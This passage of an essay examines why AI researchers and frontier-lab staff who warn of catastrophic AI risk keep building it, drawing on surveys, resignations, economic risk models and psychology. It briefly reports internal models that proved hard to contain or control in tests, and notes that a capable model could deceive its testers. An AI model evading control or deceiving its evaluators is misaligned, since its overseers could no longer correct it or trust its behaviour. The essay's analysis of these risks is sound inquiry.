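| OpenAI: 20% of its 2023 computing power for alignment | Team dissolved within a year, reportedly far short of its share | Yes, in chips that product teams wanted |
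| Anthropic: limits on military use | Refused the Pentagon's terms and lost the contract | Yes |
| Governments at Seoul: proposals on severe risks for the Paris summit | The summit turned to investment and opportunity | Yes, politically |
| Britain: a law on AI | No bill by December 2026 | Yes, politically |

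## What AI researchers and company staff believe, and whether they act on it

Surveys have asked thousands of AI researchers, the people who build the models, how dangerous they think the technology is, and the results appear to conflict. In one, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something comparably bad. In another, 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. In a third, only about 3% named existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival, as their greatest worry.

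### What the surveys asked

The 5% figure comes from Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In autumn 2023 they invited everyone they could reach who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals. About 15%, or 2,778 people, took part. Each respondent saw one of three versions of a question about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". When the question named "future AI advances" as the cause, the median answer was 5% and the mean 16%. The median was also 5% in the version that added "within the next 100 years". When the question instead named humans' inability to control advanced AI, the median was 10%.

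Those answers are inconsistent as a group, because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction and so cannot be likelier than all the ways combined. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but describing how the disaster would happen probably made it easier to imagine. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other rare events.

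The respondents were also divided on whether AI should slow down. About 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. When asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. About 70% wanted society to give safety research a higher priority, and 54% called alignment a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally rate it as more valuable to work on than other problems. Someone who sees a 5% chance of extinction, expects AI to turn out well and wants faster progress may be taking a terrible risk by working on AI, but the work is consistent with their views, so it is not an example of a value-action gap.

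These answers are now three years old, and the field has moved much faster than the respondents expected. Their combined forecast gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. An Anthropic mathematician and an unreleased version of Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis after three. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, repeated it in 2024, but its *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

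The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* polled a panel of AI experts in May and June 2026 on the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. Their median estimate for such a catastrophe by 2100 was 2% if AI progress up to 2030 was slow, and 10% if it was rapid. These figures aren't comparable with those from 2023, because the outcome is less extreme than extinction. They do suggest that experts think faster progress itself adds to the danger, and the staff of frontier labs directly affect how fast AI progresses.

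The 77% figure comes from a much smaller survey. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people and got 111 replies, mostly from academics. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those shares add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since a risk can deserve concern and still be overstated.

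Field also found that the least concerned respondents knew the least about safety research, and concluded that better communication should start with the basic concepts of that research. This resembles the failed deficit models of environmental behavior, which assumed that giving people more information would change what they did. Lack of concern could just as easily explain the lack of knowledge, because people who aren't worried have little reason to read about alignment.

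The 3% figure comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026). In the summer of 2024, they invited 99,516 people who had written online AI papers to take a survey, and they analysed 4,260 responses. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The researchers sorted the 3,718 written answers into 51 categories. The most common were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%).

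The headline figure depends on how the team categorized the answers. The full list, which Karanam published in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, puts existential risk at 3.4%, but it lists "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately. One answer in the safety category warned that human-level AI was approaching and "we are not ready". The five categories add up to 12%, though the true share could be lower because one answer could fall into as many as three categories. Even at 12%, only a minority would have named extinction or loss of control as their main worry, but about as many as named malicious use.

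The organisers of the two large surveys have criticised each other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts, an organisation focused on existential risk, ran the 2023 survey, and that asking for probabilities hides how uncertain researchers are. AI Impacts replies that its invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. O'Donovan and colleagues report a 7.6% response rate for their own survey, counting everyone who started the questionnaire. AI Impacts puts it at 4%, counting only people whose answers the team analysed. Both rates are low enough that people who did not respond could hold quite different views.

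### Why the answers differ so much

| Survey | Who answered | What they had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 2,778 authors at leading venues, 2023 | Put a probability on extinction or similar | Median of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording |
| Field | 111 academics, engineers and safety researchers | Agree or disagree that researchers should be concerned | 77% agreed |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 3,718 authors of online papers, 2024 | Name their single greatest worry | About 3% named existential risk |

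One person could easily give all three answers. Suppose a researcher thinks AI has a 5% chance of wiping out humanity and is almost certain to fill the internet with false information. She would write "5%" in the first survey, agree with the statement in the second, and quite possibly name misinformation in the third. The first survey measures how likely she thinks the disaster is, while the third records only her top concern. Field's statement is easy to accept, because disagreeing means saying researchers should not be concerned about catastrophe. Ratings and rankings also differ in environmental surveys.

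The choice of respondents can matter even more than the wording. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked nearly the same extinction question of people who had come to Harvard for a talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, the median answer was in the 40–60% range, roughly ten times the researchers' median. Kestin and Soares had told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which may have raised the figure, but most of the difference presumably comes from who attends such a talk.

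None of the three surveys of researchers separates out the staff of frontier labs. In O'Donovan and colleagues' sample, 77% worked at universities or research organisations, and only 16% of Field's respondents worked in industry. Evidence about the people who build the most capable models comes mostly from what individuals have said and done.

### Researchers who left

*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the best-known departures from AI companies. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, aged 75, to speak freely about the risks, and he has put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI a year later, and Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Both kept building AI. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks, and Sutskever founded a company whose only planned product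 is a safe superintelligence. Their resignations are good evidence that they distrusted OpenAI, but weaker evidence that they thought the work should stop.

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". The letter, quoted in armageddonprose's *Anthropic ‘Head of the Safeguards Research Team’ Resigns*, also described "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", which is close to a definition of the value-action gap from someone experiencing it. But Sharma was writing about several crises, including bioweapons, and did not accuse Anthropic of any particular failure. Axios (2026) reported that he was leaving partly to write poetry.

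The resignation of a far less senior employee drew the most attention. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he had left Anthropic because both companies were "gambling with our lives". He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, so his job was to make models more capable. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026), Coxon thought that many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake. He wrote that Anthropic's staff had, but that they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly.

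In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, but he worried about what would happen next, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought colleagues sometimes used "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China to justify pushing ahead. The Washington Times (2026) quotes him calling the race "a hubristic gamble" that no private company should launch, though he believed recent security incidents had made agreements to slow down more achievable.

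He left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested (become his to keep), and so gave up stock in a company about to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. His resignation was therefore a costly action, meaning a step that gives up revenue, position, pay or votes, as opposed to a statement or a signature. The sacrifice was only partial, because he kept his shares in OpenAI. Colleagues whose shares had already vested could have resigned and kept them, so the financial cost of leaving does not simply rise with seniority.

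### Those who share the fear and stay

Coxon's colleagues largely agreed with his account of the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within a decade and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Joe Benton, another safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". Amodei still published a plan to keep building AI.

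Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing AI systems, gave the fullest explanation. Writing in a personal capacity, he said that developers continue because of "commercial incentives" and because they believe they are racing against less responsible rivals. The second reason is the participation argument, which holds that a worried person or company lowers the risk by building AI because less careful builders would otherwise lead. Marks also gave his own reason: "I hope my work will reduce the chance of these extinction-level bad outcomes." He wrote that many staff, himself included, "desperately want to slow down".

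Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, joined its board and safety committee in September 2026 for much the same reason. He had long expected AI to develop gradually enough for people to make it safe. The same week, he wrote that he now saw a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, and that "most people could die", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

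Hubinger, Marks, Benton and Christiano all work on safety, which gives them a reason to stay that Coxon didn't have. When a safety researcher resigns, the company may become less able to find dangerous behaviour, whereas losing a pretraining researcher reduces, at least for a while, its ability to make models more powerful. "I am here to reduce the risk" therefore explains Marks's job much better than Coxon's old one. It doesn't fully explain even Marks's, since good safety work can also help a company release its next model sooner.

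Outsiders found it hard to take the warnings at face value. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a public-relations blunder or fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing. Coxon, unlike Hubinger, could answer the marketing charge by pointing out that he no longer stood to gain from a higher Anthropic share price. His post had 169 million views within five days, against 6.1 million for Leike's, though views don't measure how many people believed him. His financial sacrifice may have helped the post spread, but Lichtenberg points out that Americans had turned against data centres earlier in the year, and that posts sometimes spread for nearly arbitrary reasons.

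### Doubts about the strongest models

Two months later, doubts about the companies' plans appeared to be common among staff. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report published on 24 November, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. The sources said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had proved difficult or impossible to contain or control in tests. Some employees thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

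Employees who understood the possible consequences of releasing these models told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. This seems to conflict with Marks's statement that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Marks may have been thinking of senior researchers. Or executives may be as worried as he says, but their staff mostly see product launches and infer that they are not.

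OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security. Such a delay is a real but modest sacrifice. Mills's report is good evidence that the argument inside the companies is serious, but we cannot tell from two dozen anonymous sources what share of staff hold these views, especially since people who are alarmed have more reason to talk to a journalist.

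### How many people leave

AI companies don't publish their employees' reasons for leaving, so the share who left over safety can only be estimated roughly. Nolan reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to slow the pace of automated AI development. Lichtenberg names five prominent people who left over safety between May 2023 and September 2026, which is less than 0.4% of 1,300. If ten times as many had left for that reason, most of them quietly, the share would be about 4%. Both percentages would be lower if measured against the labs' whole workforce, which is much larger than the number of signatories.

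Leaving over safety therefore seems to be rare, even among people worried enough to sign a public letter. The estimate misses anyone who left over safety but gave a different reason. It also misses people who were never on staff because they turned down a job at a frontier lab, or didn't apply, over the risk. They may have acted on their concern more consistently than anyone who resigned.

### Climate researchers who fly

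Climate researchers face a milder version of the same problem, because their work often involves flying. Lorraine Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 academics from many countries and disciplines for *Use of aviation by climate change researchers* (2020). Climate researchers took about five flights a year, compared with about four for other researchers. Among professors, the figures were about nine and eight. Climate researchers were also more likely to have tried to fly less or to have paid to offset their emissions.

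Knowing more about climate change did not stop climate researchers from flying. Academic careers depend on conferences, fieldwork and collaborations that involve travel, and professors, who have the most freedom to refuse, flew the most. AI staff may be in a similar position, because their standing and pay depend on working where the strongest models are. People in both groups who feel a conflict between their concerns and their work tend to try partial remedies, such as buying carbon offsets or signing a letter, before they consider giving up their jobs.

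Audiences notice when people don't act on their stated beliefs. In *Statements about climate researchers' carbon footprints affect their credibility and the impact of their advice* (2016), Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber asked people to read about a researcher who recommended saving energy. Readers who were told that the researcher had a large carbon footprint found the researcher much less credible and were less inclined to save energy themselves. This was true whether or not readers thought climate change was important. In a 2019 follow-up, the same team found that a large footprint also reduced support for the policies a speaker recommended, but that speakers who had since cut their emissions recovered much of their credibility.

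These online experiments involved imaginary researchers, measured intentions rather than behaviour, and didn't test warnings about AI. Their results could still help explain why the public might treat a warning from a well-paid Anthropic employee as marketing, and why the same warning might be more persuasive if the employee gave up their shares. An insider's knowledge could offset some of the lost credibility, though.

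The comparison is weakest on harm. A climate researcher's flight adds a tiny amount to a problem that billions of people cause, and the research it serves may help reduce emissions. A safety researcher at a frontier lab is in a roughly similar position, accepting some complicity to do useful work. Someone who trains more powerful models while believing they could kill everyone is closer to a petroleum engineer who worries about the climate. Only a few thousand people train such models, so each of them contributes far more to the danger than any one passenger does to global warming.

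## Telling insincerity, consistent reasoning and self-justification apart

Someone who says that AI could kill everyone but keeps building it may not mean the warning, may mean it and have concluded that building is still right, or may mean it and have found excuses not to act on it. All three can do the same job in the same way, so their conduct alone cannot distinguish them. Under the Campbell paradigm, which infers attitudes from conduct, they would get the same score. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), when a company warns of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to go faster, critics see either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing, although many insiders believe the danger is real.

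### Warnings as marketing

In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng lists what people in AI can gain by frightening the public. Fear can attract investors, since a technology that could destroy the world must be worth a lot. It is also cheap publicity, and it lets a company present itself as the safe alternative to its rivals. It can also persuade governments to regulate competitors heavily, including those that let anyone download their models. Ng admits that any particular person's motives are hard to guess.

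The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* makes the case against Anthropic. In January 2026 the company's CEO, Dario Amodei, published an essay describing five kinds of existential risk from AI. Seventeen days later Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. Amodei's remedies included transparency laws, research into how models work inside, and progressive taxation. The New Republic finds these too modest for someone who really thinks AI could destabilise civilisation within a year or two.

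The timing is weak evidence of insincerity. A $30 billion funding round normally takes longer than 17 days to arrange, and Anthropic issues warnings and raises money so often that one is bound to come soon after the other. The mismatch between the danger described and the remedies proposed is stronger evidence, but it would also fit a sincere person who had talked himself out of anything drastic.

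Quanta Magazine (2026) finds marketing in system cards, the documents in which companies describe a model's training, failures and safety problems. The cards resemble the side-effect warnings on medicines, but companies publish them voluntarily. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 described alarming behaviour by the model but left out the human prompts and interventions behind it. Such an omission makes a product sound more powerful than it is. But outside graders criticise companies that publish no safety report, so a company can look manipulative for disclosing alarming results or secretive for withholding them.

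Warnings about AI risk began before AI companies had anything to sell, which suggests that they are not only marketing. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that it was demonstrably false to call the warnings a publicity stunt, because the concerns were decades older than OpenAI or Anthropic. He allowed that executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product (openparliament.ca). Sam Altman wrote, shortly before co-founding OpenAI in 2015, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

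However, the age of an idea doesn't show that a particular executive believes it, and a founder with no product still needs funding. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this point in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suspect that around 2015 a talented executive could win attention and tens of millions of dollars by telling worried funders that AI might end the world. They think the danger is even greater than executives admit, so they have no motive to dismiss the warnings as hype.

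Another test is who gives the warnings. Most of the largest sellers of AI have played the danger down, which would be surprising if fear helped to sell it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was not at all worried about human-level AI arriving, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven. Altman became more optimistic as OpenAI grew. In November 2023 he said he didn't think everyone would go extinct, and an essay he published the next year did not mention extinction. So warnings seem to be a liability for an established company, though they may still have helped young ones to stand out. Altman may have stopped feigning concern once it stopped helping OpenAI, or he may have changed his mind.

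Warnings that hurt the speaker are the hardest to explain as marketing. Jacob Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he resigned. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) credits him for this but complains that his post named no project to shut down, no leader who should resign and no law to pass. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting". A vague warning is less risky for the speaker than a specific one because it reveals no secrets and accuses nobody by name. Forlini concedes that it may also make it easier for colleagues to speak up.

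Weeks before Anthropic's planned stock market listing, Evan Hubinger admitted that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which looks even less like advertising. The journalist Derek Thompson counts dozens of politicians who responded to the affair by calling for new safety rules (*AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, 2026). The computer scientist Cal Newport endorsed a boycott of Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer products in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*.

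A determined critic can still count all of this as marketing. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute quoted Anthropic's June 2026 endorsement of an option to pause as an example of companies spreading fear to manufacture public trust. But if boasts, warnings and calls for a pause are all advertising, no public statement could count against the theory. Better evidence would be internal messages in which executives planned warnings they did not believe, or public warnings that grew stronger before each funding round and weaker whenever a law was under consideration. OpenAI turned against licensing once Congress might have acted on it, which fits the last pattern.

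Some critics object to the warnings whether or not they are sincere. Emily Bender, quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), thinks they distract from present harms, such as environmental damage and the exploitation of workers. Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, calls them "doom trolling" and wants the labs to behave like ordinary consumer companies by explaining what their products do and affirming that they don't intend any existential damage. That is good advice for a company that doesn't believe its own warnings, but it would only help a sincere company hide the gap between its fears and its conduct.

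### Staying in the race to make it safer

An example with invented numbers shows when the participation argument works. Suppose the probability of a catastrophe that kills everyone is 20% if a careful lab stays in the race and 22% if it leaves the lead to less careful builders. In a world of eight billion people, leaving would add 160 million expected deaths. Anyone who believed these figures would be wrong to shut the lab down, even though a 20% risk is appalling.

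Now suppose the lab's presence makes its rivals hurry and spend less time on safety. The figures might then swap, to 22% if the lab stays and 20% if it leaves, and staying would cause 160 million more deaths on average. In both cases, an observer would see a lab that warns of roughly a one-in-five chance of disaster, employs safety researchers and keeps releasing models.

Suppose the lab has a one in four chance of building the decisive system first, and that the risk would then be 14%, compared with 22% if a rival built it first. The overall risk is a quarter of 14% plus three quarters of 22%, or 20%, which is two points lower than if a rival were certain to be first. If the extra competition adds more than two points to everyone's risk, the benefit disappears. Experts disagree about the total risk by tens of points, so nobody can measure a difference of two. Whether the lab reduces the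 risk depends on how much more careful it is than its rivals and how much it speeds them up, and people who run a lab are likely to judge both too favorably.

The companies' history gives some reason for doubt. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström recounts in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025) that DeepMind's founders set out to create superintelligence for the benefit of all humanity. OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and then xAI distrusted OpenAI. The distrust may have been justified each time, but the result was four competitors instead of one, and at most one of them can be the most careful.

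In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts that while he was working on safety at OpenAI, friends asked him whether the company had endangered the whole world by teaming up with Microsoft and baiting Google into a race. But when he asked them whether he should stop his own work there, which included ways to identify AI-written text, they urged him to continue. The argument for taking part in AI development can therefore be right for an employee even when it is wrong for the company.

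Other conduct is more revealing than the building itself. A lab that builds only because others would do it less carefully has good reason to:

- support binding rules that cover its rivals as well;
- seek an international agreement and say in advance which terms would make it stop;
- spend heavily on safety and share the results, even with competitors;
- avoid pushing the frontier forward faster than it needs to in order to keep its influence;
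- publish its estimate of the risk both with and without its own participation, so that outsiders can challenge it.

Yudkowsky and Soares applied the second of these tests in 2025 when they argued that anyone who truly dreaded both a Chinese victory and an American one would at least bring up a treaty. Since then, Amodei and two of OpenAI's most senior research leaders have signed the July 2026 letter on pacing AI development. Thompson objects that most people who write such things go back to work and build more powerful AI. Going back to work is consistent with the participation argument if they want everyone to slow down together, but the argument would be more convincing if they also supported binding laws when legislators proposed them. The record on state bills shows that Anthropic has mostly done so, while Google and Meta have not.

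In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones estimates how much a country that took the danger seriously should spend on reducing it. He argues that the value Americans place on avoiding death implies that each would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of dying, which is more than a year's GDP per person. If the danger falls within the next two decades, that could justify spending 5% of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works. His full model supports spending at least 1% in most scenarios, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight. In the United States, 1% is more than $300 billion a year. Britain's £100 million taskforce of 2023 cost about 0.004% of British GDP. No company could spend $300 billion a year by itself, but one that believed the risk was 10% could lobby governments to spend on that scale.

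### Risks that some people would accept

A builder can also be consistent without mentioning rivals, by holding that the benefits of AI justify the danger. In an earlier paper, published in a journal in 2024, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, worked out when that would be true. He imagined an AI that makes consumption grow at a rate g of 10% a year but carries a risk δ of 1% a year of ending humanity. People should keep using it until

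v(c) = g / δ

v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, c. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 each a year, so v is now about 6. That is less than g/δ, which is 10, so the AI is worth using at first. As people get richer, they have more to lose and less need for more money, so v rises, and they should stop using the AI once v reaches 10.

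How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal, which economists express as a number, γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, and v rises only with the natural logarithm of consumption. To raise v by 4, consumption must grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, which takes 40 years. By then the chance of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. If γ is 2, the satisfaction that consumption can bring has a ceiling, and people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is only 5, which is already below 6, so they should never start.

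In a second version of the model, people take the whole risk at once, and AI may also help them live longer. The table shows the largest extinction risk they should accept.

| γ | Consumption grows 10% a year | Consumption becomes infinite | Consumption grows 10% a year and death rates halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies barely more risk than rapid growth does, because it cannot lift people above the ceiling. Longer lives justify far more risk. Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%. If AI brought only wealth, his estimate would be at least twice the acceptable risk when γ is 2 and at least five times when γ is 3. If AI also doubled life expectancy from 100 years to 200, as the last column assumes, his whole range would be acceptable.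 An executive who expects AI to cure most diseases can therefore build it without being inconsistent.

The model compares using AI with never using it, which leaves out delay, the option that most worried people want. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait until safety research has lowered the risk. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, an online extension of his model, was corrected in August 2025 and now finds that a pause is the best choice under some assumptions. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and many people would disagree.

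Rich people should be more cautious than poor ones in this model because they gain less from further consumption, so it is odd that billionaires would take the gamble. In lecture slides, Jones (2025) wonders whether entrepreneurs are not very averse to risk. Newport guesses instead that Altman, Amodei and many of their employees see themselves as prophets of a superintelligence that will either heal the world or destroy it. Someone who placed no ceiling on the value of what AI could bring might accept almost any risk short of certain extinction. A few people don't regard extinction as a clear loss, so they have no value-action gap to explain. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the technique of training AI by reward, has asked whether it would be so bad if AI replaced humans.

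In *Should GPT exist?* (February 2023), Aaronson called this appetite for risk a person's "Faust parameter", which he defined as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that humanity could learn the answers to its greatest questions. He admitted that his own might be as high as 2%. Curiosity and wonder were central to his reasons for wanting AI research to continue, and he looked forward to the science that later models might produce.

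Many readers mistook Aaronson's 2% Faust parameter for his estimate of the danger. When they pressed him, he gave that estimate too, and it was also about 2%, for the chance that the AI race would play a central part in human extinction. In *On being wrong about AI*, he joked that he had reached this figure by taking the geometric mean of the roughly 50% that his most worried friends thought sane and the 0.1% that everyone else did. With both numbers at 2%, he could just about support going ahead. If he had accepted Hubinger's 10% and kept the same Faust parameter, he would have had to favor stopping.

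Häggström uses the term more broadly, for the chance of extinction a person would accept from AI development as a whole, and he warns against applying it to one release at a time. If each release carried a separate 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. Treating the risks as equal is too simple, since the models released so far have been much less dangerous than later ones may be. But the calculation shows how a company could accept an enormous total risk without ever making a decision that looked reckless.

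His other objection is that an executive with a high Faust parameter may be consistent and still have no right to impose it on everyone else without their consent. He imagines a taxi driver who could save five minutes by jumping a gap in an opening bridge, with a 1% chance of killing everyone, and who at least asks the passengers first. Häggström accepts that no large project could go ahead if every person on Earth had a veto, so he wants voters to decide through elections in which AI risk is a central issue.

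Many people who build AI may simply expect things to go well. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down arguments about AI from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect, and much less in their values. The researchers point out that the guests' private reasoning may have differed from what they said in public.

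### Concern that people explain away

The psychologist Leon Festinger proposed in 1957 that people feel discomfort, which he called cognitive dissonance, when they hold conflicting beliefs or act against a belief, and that they relieve it by changing whatever is easiest to change. Two years later, he and James Carlsmith had students spend an hour on tedious tasks, such as turning pegs, and then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next student that the tasks were fun. On a scale from −5 to 5, the students paid $1 later rated the tasks at 1.35, and those paid $20 rated them at −0.05. Festinger and Carlsmith concluded that $20 was reason enough to lie, whereas the students paid $1 had to persuade themselves that they had been telling the truth.

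In 2024 David Vaidis and colleagues published the largest test of dissonance theory, an experiment in 39 laboratories with almost 4,900 participants that used a later version of the method. Students wrote an essay against their own opinion, and some were reminded that they were free to refuse. The theory predicts that those who felt free would change their minds more, but they did not. Opinions shifted in both groups after writing the essay, so people seem to move towards what they have argued, though perhaps not because of dissonance, as Festinger proposed.

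An AI researcher on a huge salary resembles the students paid $20 in the original experiment, who had a good excuse and no need to deceive themselves. Self-persuasion should therefore be strongest in people who could earn as much elsewhere and who joined a lab because they thought it was the right thing to do. Hubinger and his colleagues have not made themselves comfortable by lowering their estimates of the danger. If they have distorted any belief, it is more likely the belief that their own presence helps, which nobody can check.

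Moral licensing is the idea that a good deed makes people feel entitled to a bad one. In 2009 Sonya Sachdeva, Rumen Iliev and Douglas Medin asked 46 students to write a story about themselves using either flattering or unflattering words, then invited them to give to charity. Those who used flattering words gave $1.07 on average, compared with $5.30 for the others. Irene Blanken and colleagues tried three times to reproduce the result, the last time with 940 people, and failed each time. Blanken's later meta-analysis of 91 studies found a modest licensing effect of 0.31 standard deviations, but when Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott corrected it for journals' tendency to publish positive results, they got estimates between about zero and 0.2.

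There is too little evidence to be very confident that signing an open letter makes AI researchers feel entitled to carry on building. Ng expects roughly the opposite. He thinks people who have given a mild warning feel obliged to stay consistent with it and grow more alarmist over time. The wish to stay consistent might also push them to act, as it may have done with Coxon.

In his theory of moral disengagement, Albert Bandura listed eight ways people excuse themselves from their own moral standards, including claiming a higher purpose, comparing themselves with someone worse, using euphemisms, playing down the harm, and dehumanising the victims. In a 1975 experiment by Bandura and two colleagues, students who believed they were punishing a group's bad decisions with electric shocks chose stronger shocks after overhearing someone describe the group as an "animalistic, rotten bunch".

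That experiment lacks a large modern replication, and most later evidence comes from questionnaires. In 2014, Gianluca Gini and colleagues combined 27 samples of children and teenagers and found a correlation of 0.28 between moral disengagement and aggression, which doesn't show that the justifications came before the aggression. A 2005 study of American prisons by Michael Osofsky, Bandura and Philip Zimbardo is more relevant to the workplace. They reported that staff who carried out executions endorsed more such justifications than guards who took no part. Staff may have adopted the justifications through doing the job, or people who already accepted them may have been more willing to do it.

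AI staff have little reason to dehumanise the possible victims, who include their own families. Another of Bandura's eight excuses, comparing oneself with someone worse, fits them better. "We are more careful than our rivals" is almost exactly that excuse, and it is also the main premise of the participation argument.

### Excuses that may also be true

The same difficulty arises in climate politics. In 2020 William Lamb and colleagues described four groups of "discourses of climate delay", arguments that accept the problem but justify doing little about it. Arguments similar to those in each group appear in the debate about AI.

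| Group | In climate politics | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect responsibility | Our country emits little, so others should act first | China or a less careful company would carry on |
| Push solutions that change little | New technology and voluntary targets will be enough | Voluntary tests before release will catch dangerous models |
| Emphasise the downsides | Climate policy will hurt workers and the poor | A pause would delay cures for disease |
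| Surrender | It is too late, or society cannot change | Nobody can stop the technology |

Lamb and colleagues accept that people often make these arguments in good faith and that many contain some truth. The AI versions need checking one by one. The third could be sound, because in Jones's model longer lives justify far more risk than wealth does. The second looks weak because, as Häggström points out, no finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will meet, and a clever enough model could deceive its testers. Testing also requires running the model inside the company first, which is itself a risk.

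On China, Häggström replies that Chinese leaders are probably no keener than American ones to destroy the world. Yudkowsky and Soares add that nobody gave China as the reason when OpenAI began, and they suspect that AI researchers adopted that reason later because it sounded right. They may well be right about the argument's origin, but a reason found after the fact can still be a good one, and Chinese companies do now build strong models.

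A stated reason is an excuse if it stops applying and the conduct stays the same. A company that races only because of China should stop wanting to race once China accepts verifiable limits. If its leaders instead kept finding new reasons to continue, it would be fair to conclude that none of them had ever driven the decision.

### Two attempts at a diagnosis

Häggström begins by ruling out ignorance, since Altman and Amodei have talked about the danger for years. He then offers four explanations for why they build anyway:

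- if we don't do it, someone else will;
- humanity will be better off if we get there first;
- we can handle it, a confidence he calls macho;
- short-term incentives within the company and the market reward it.

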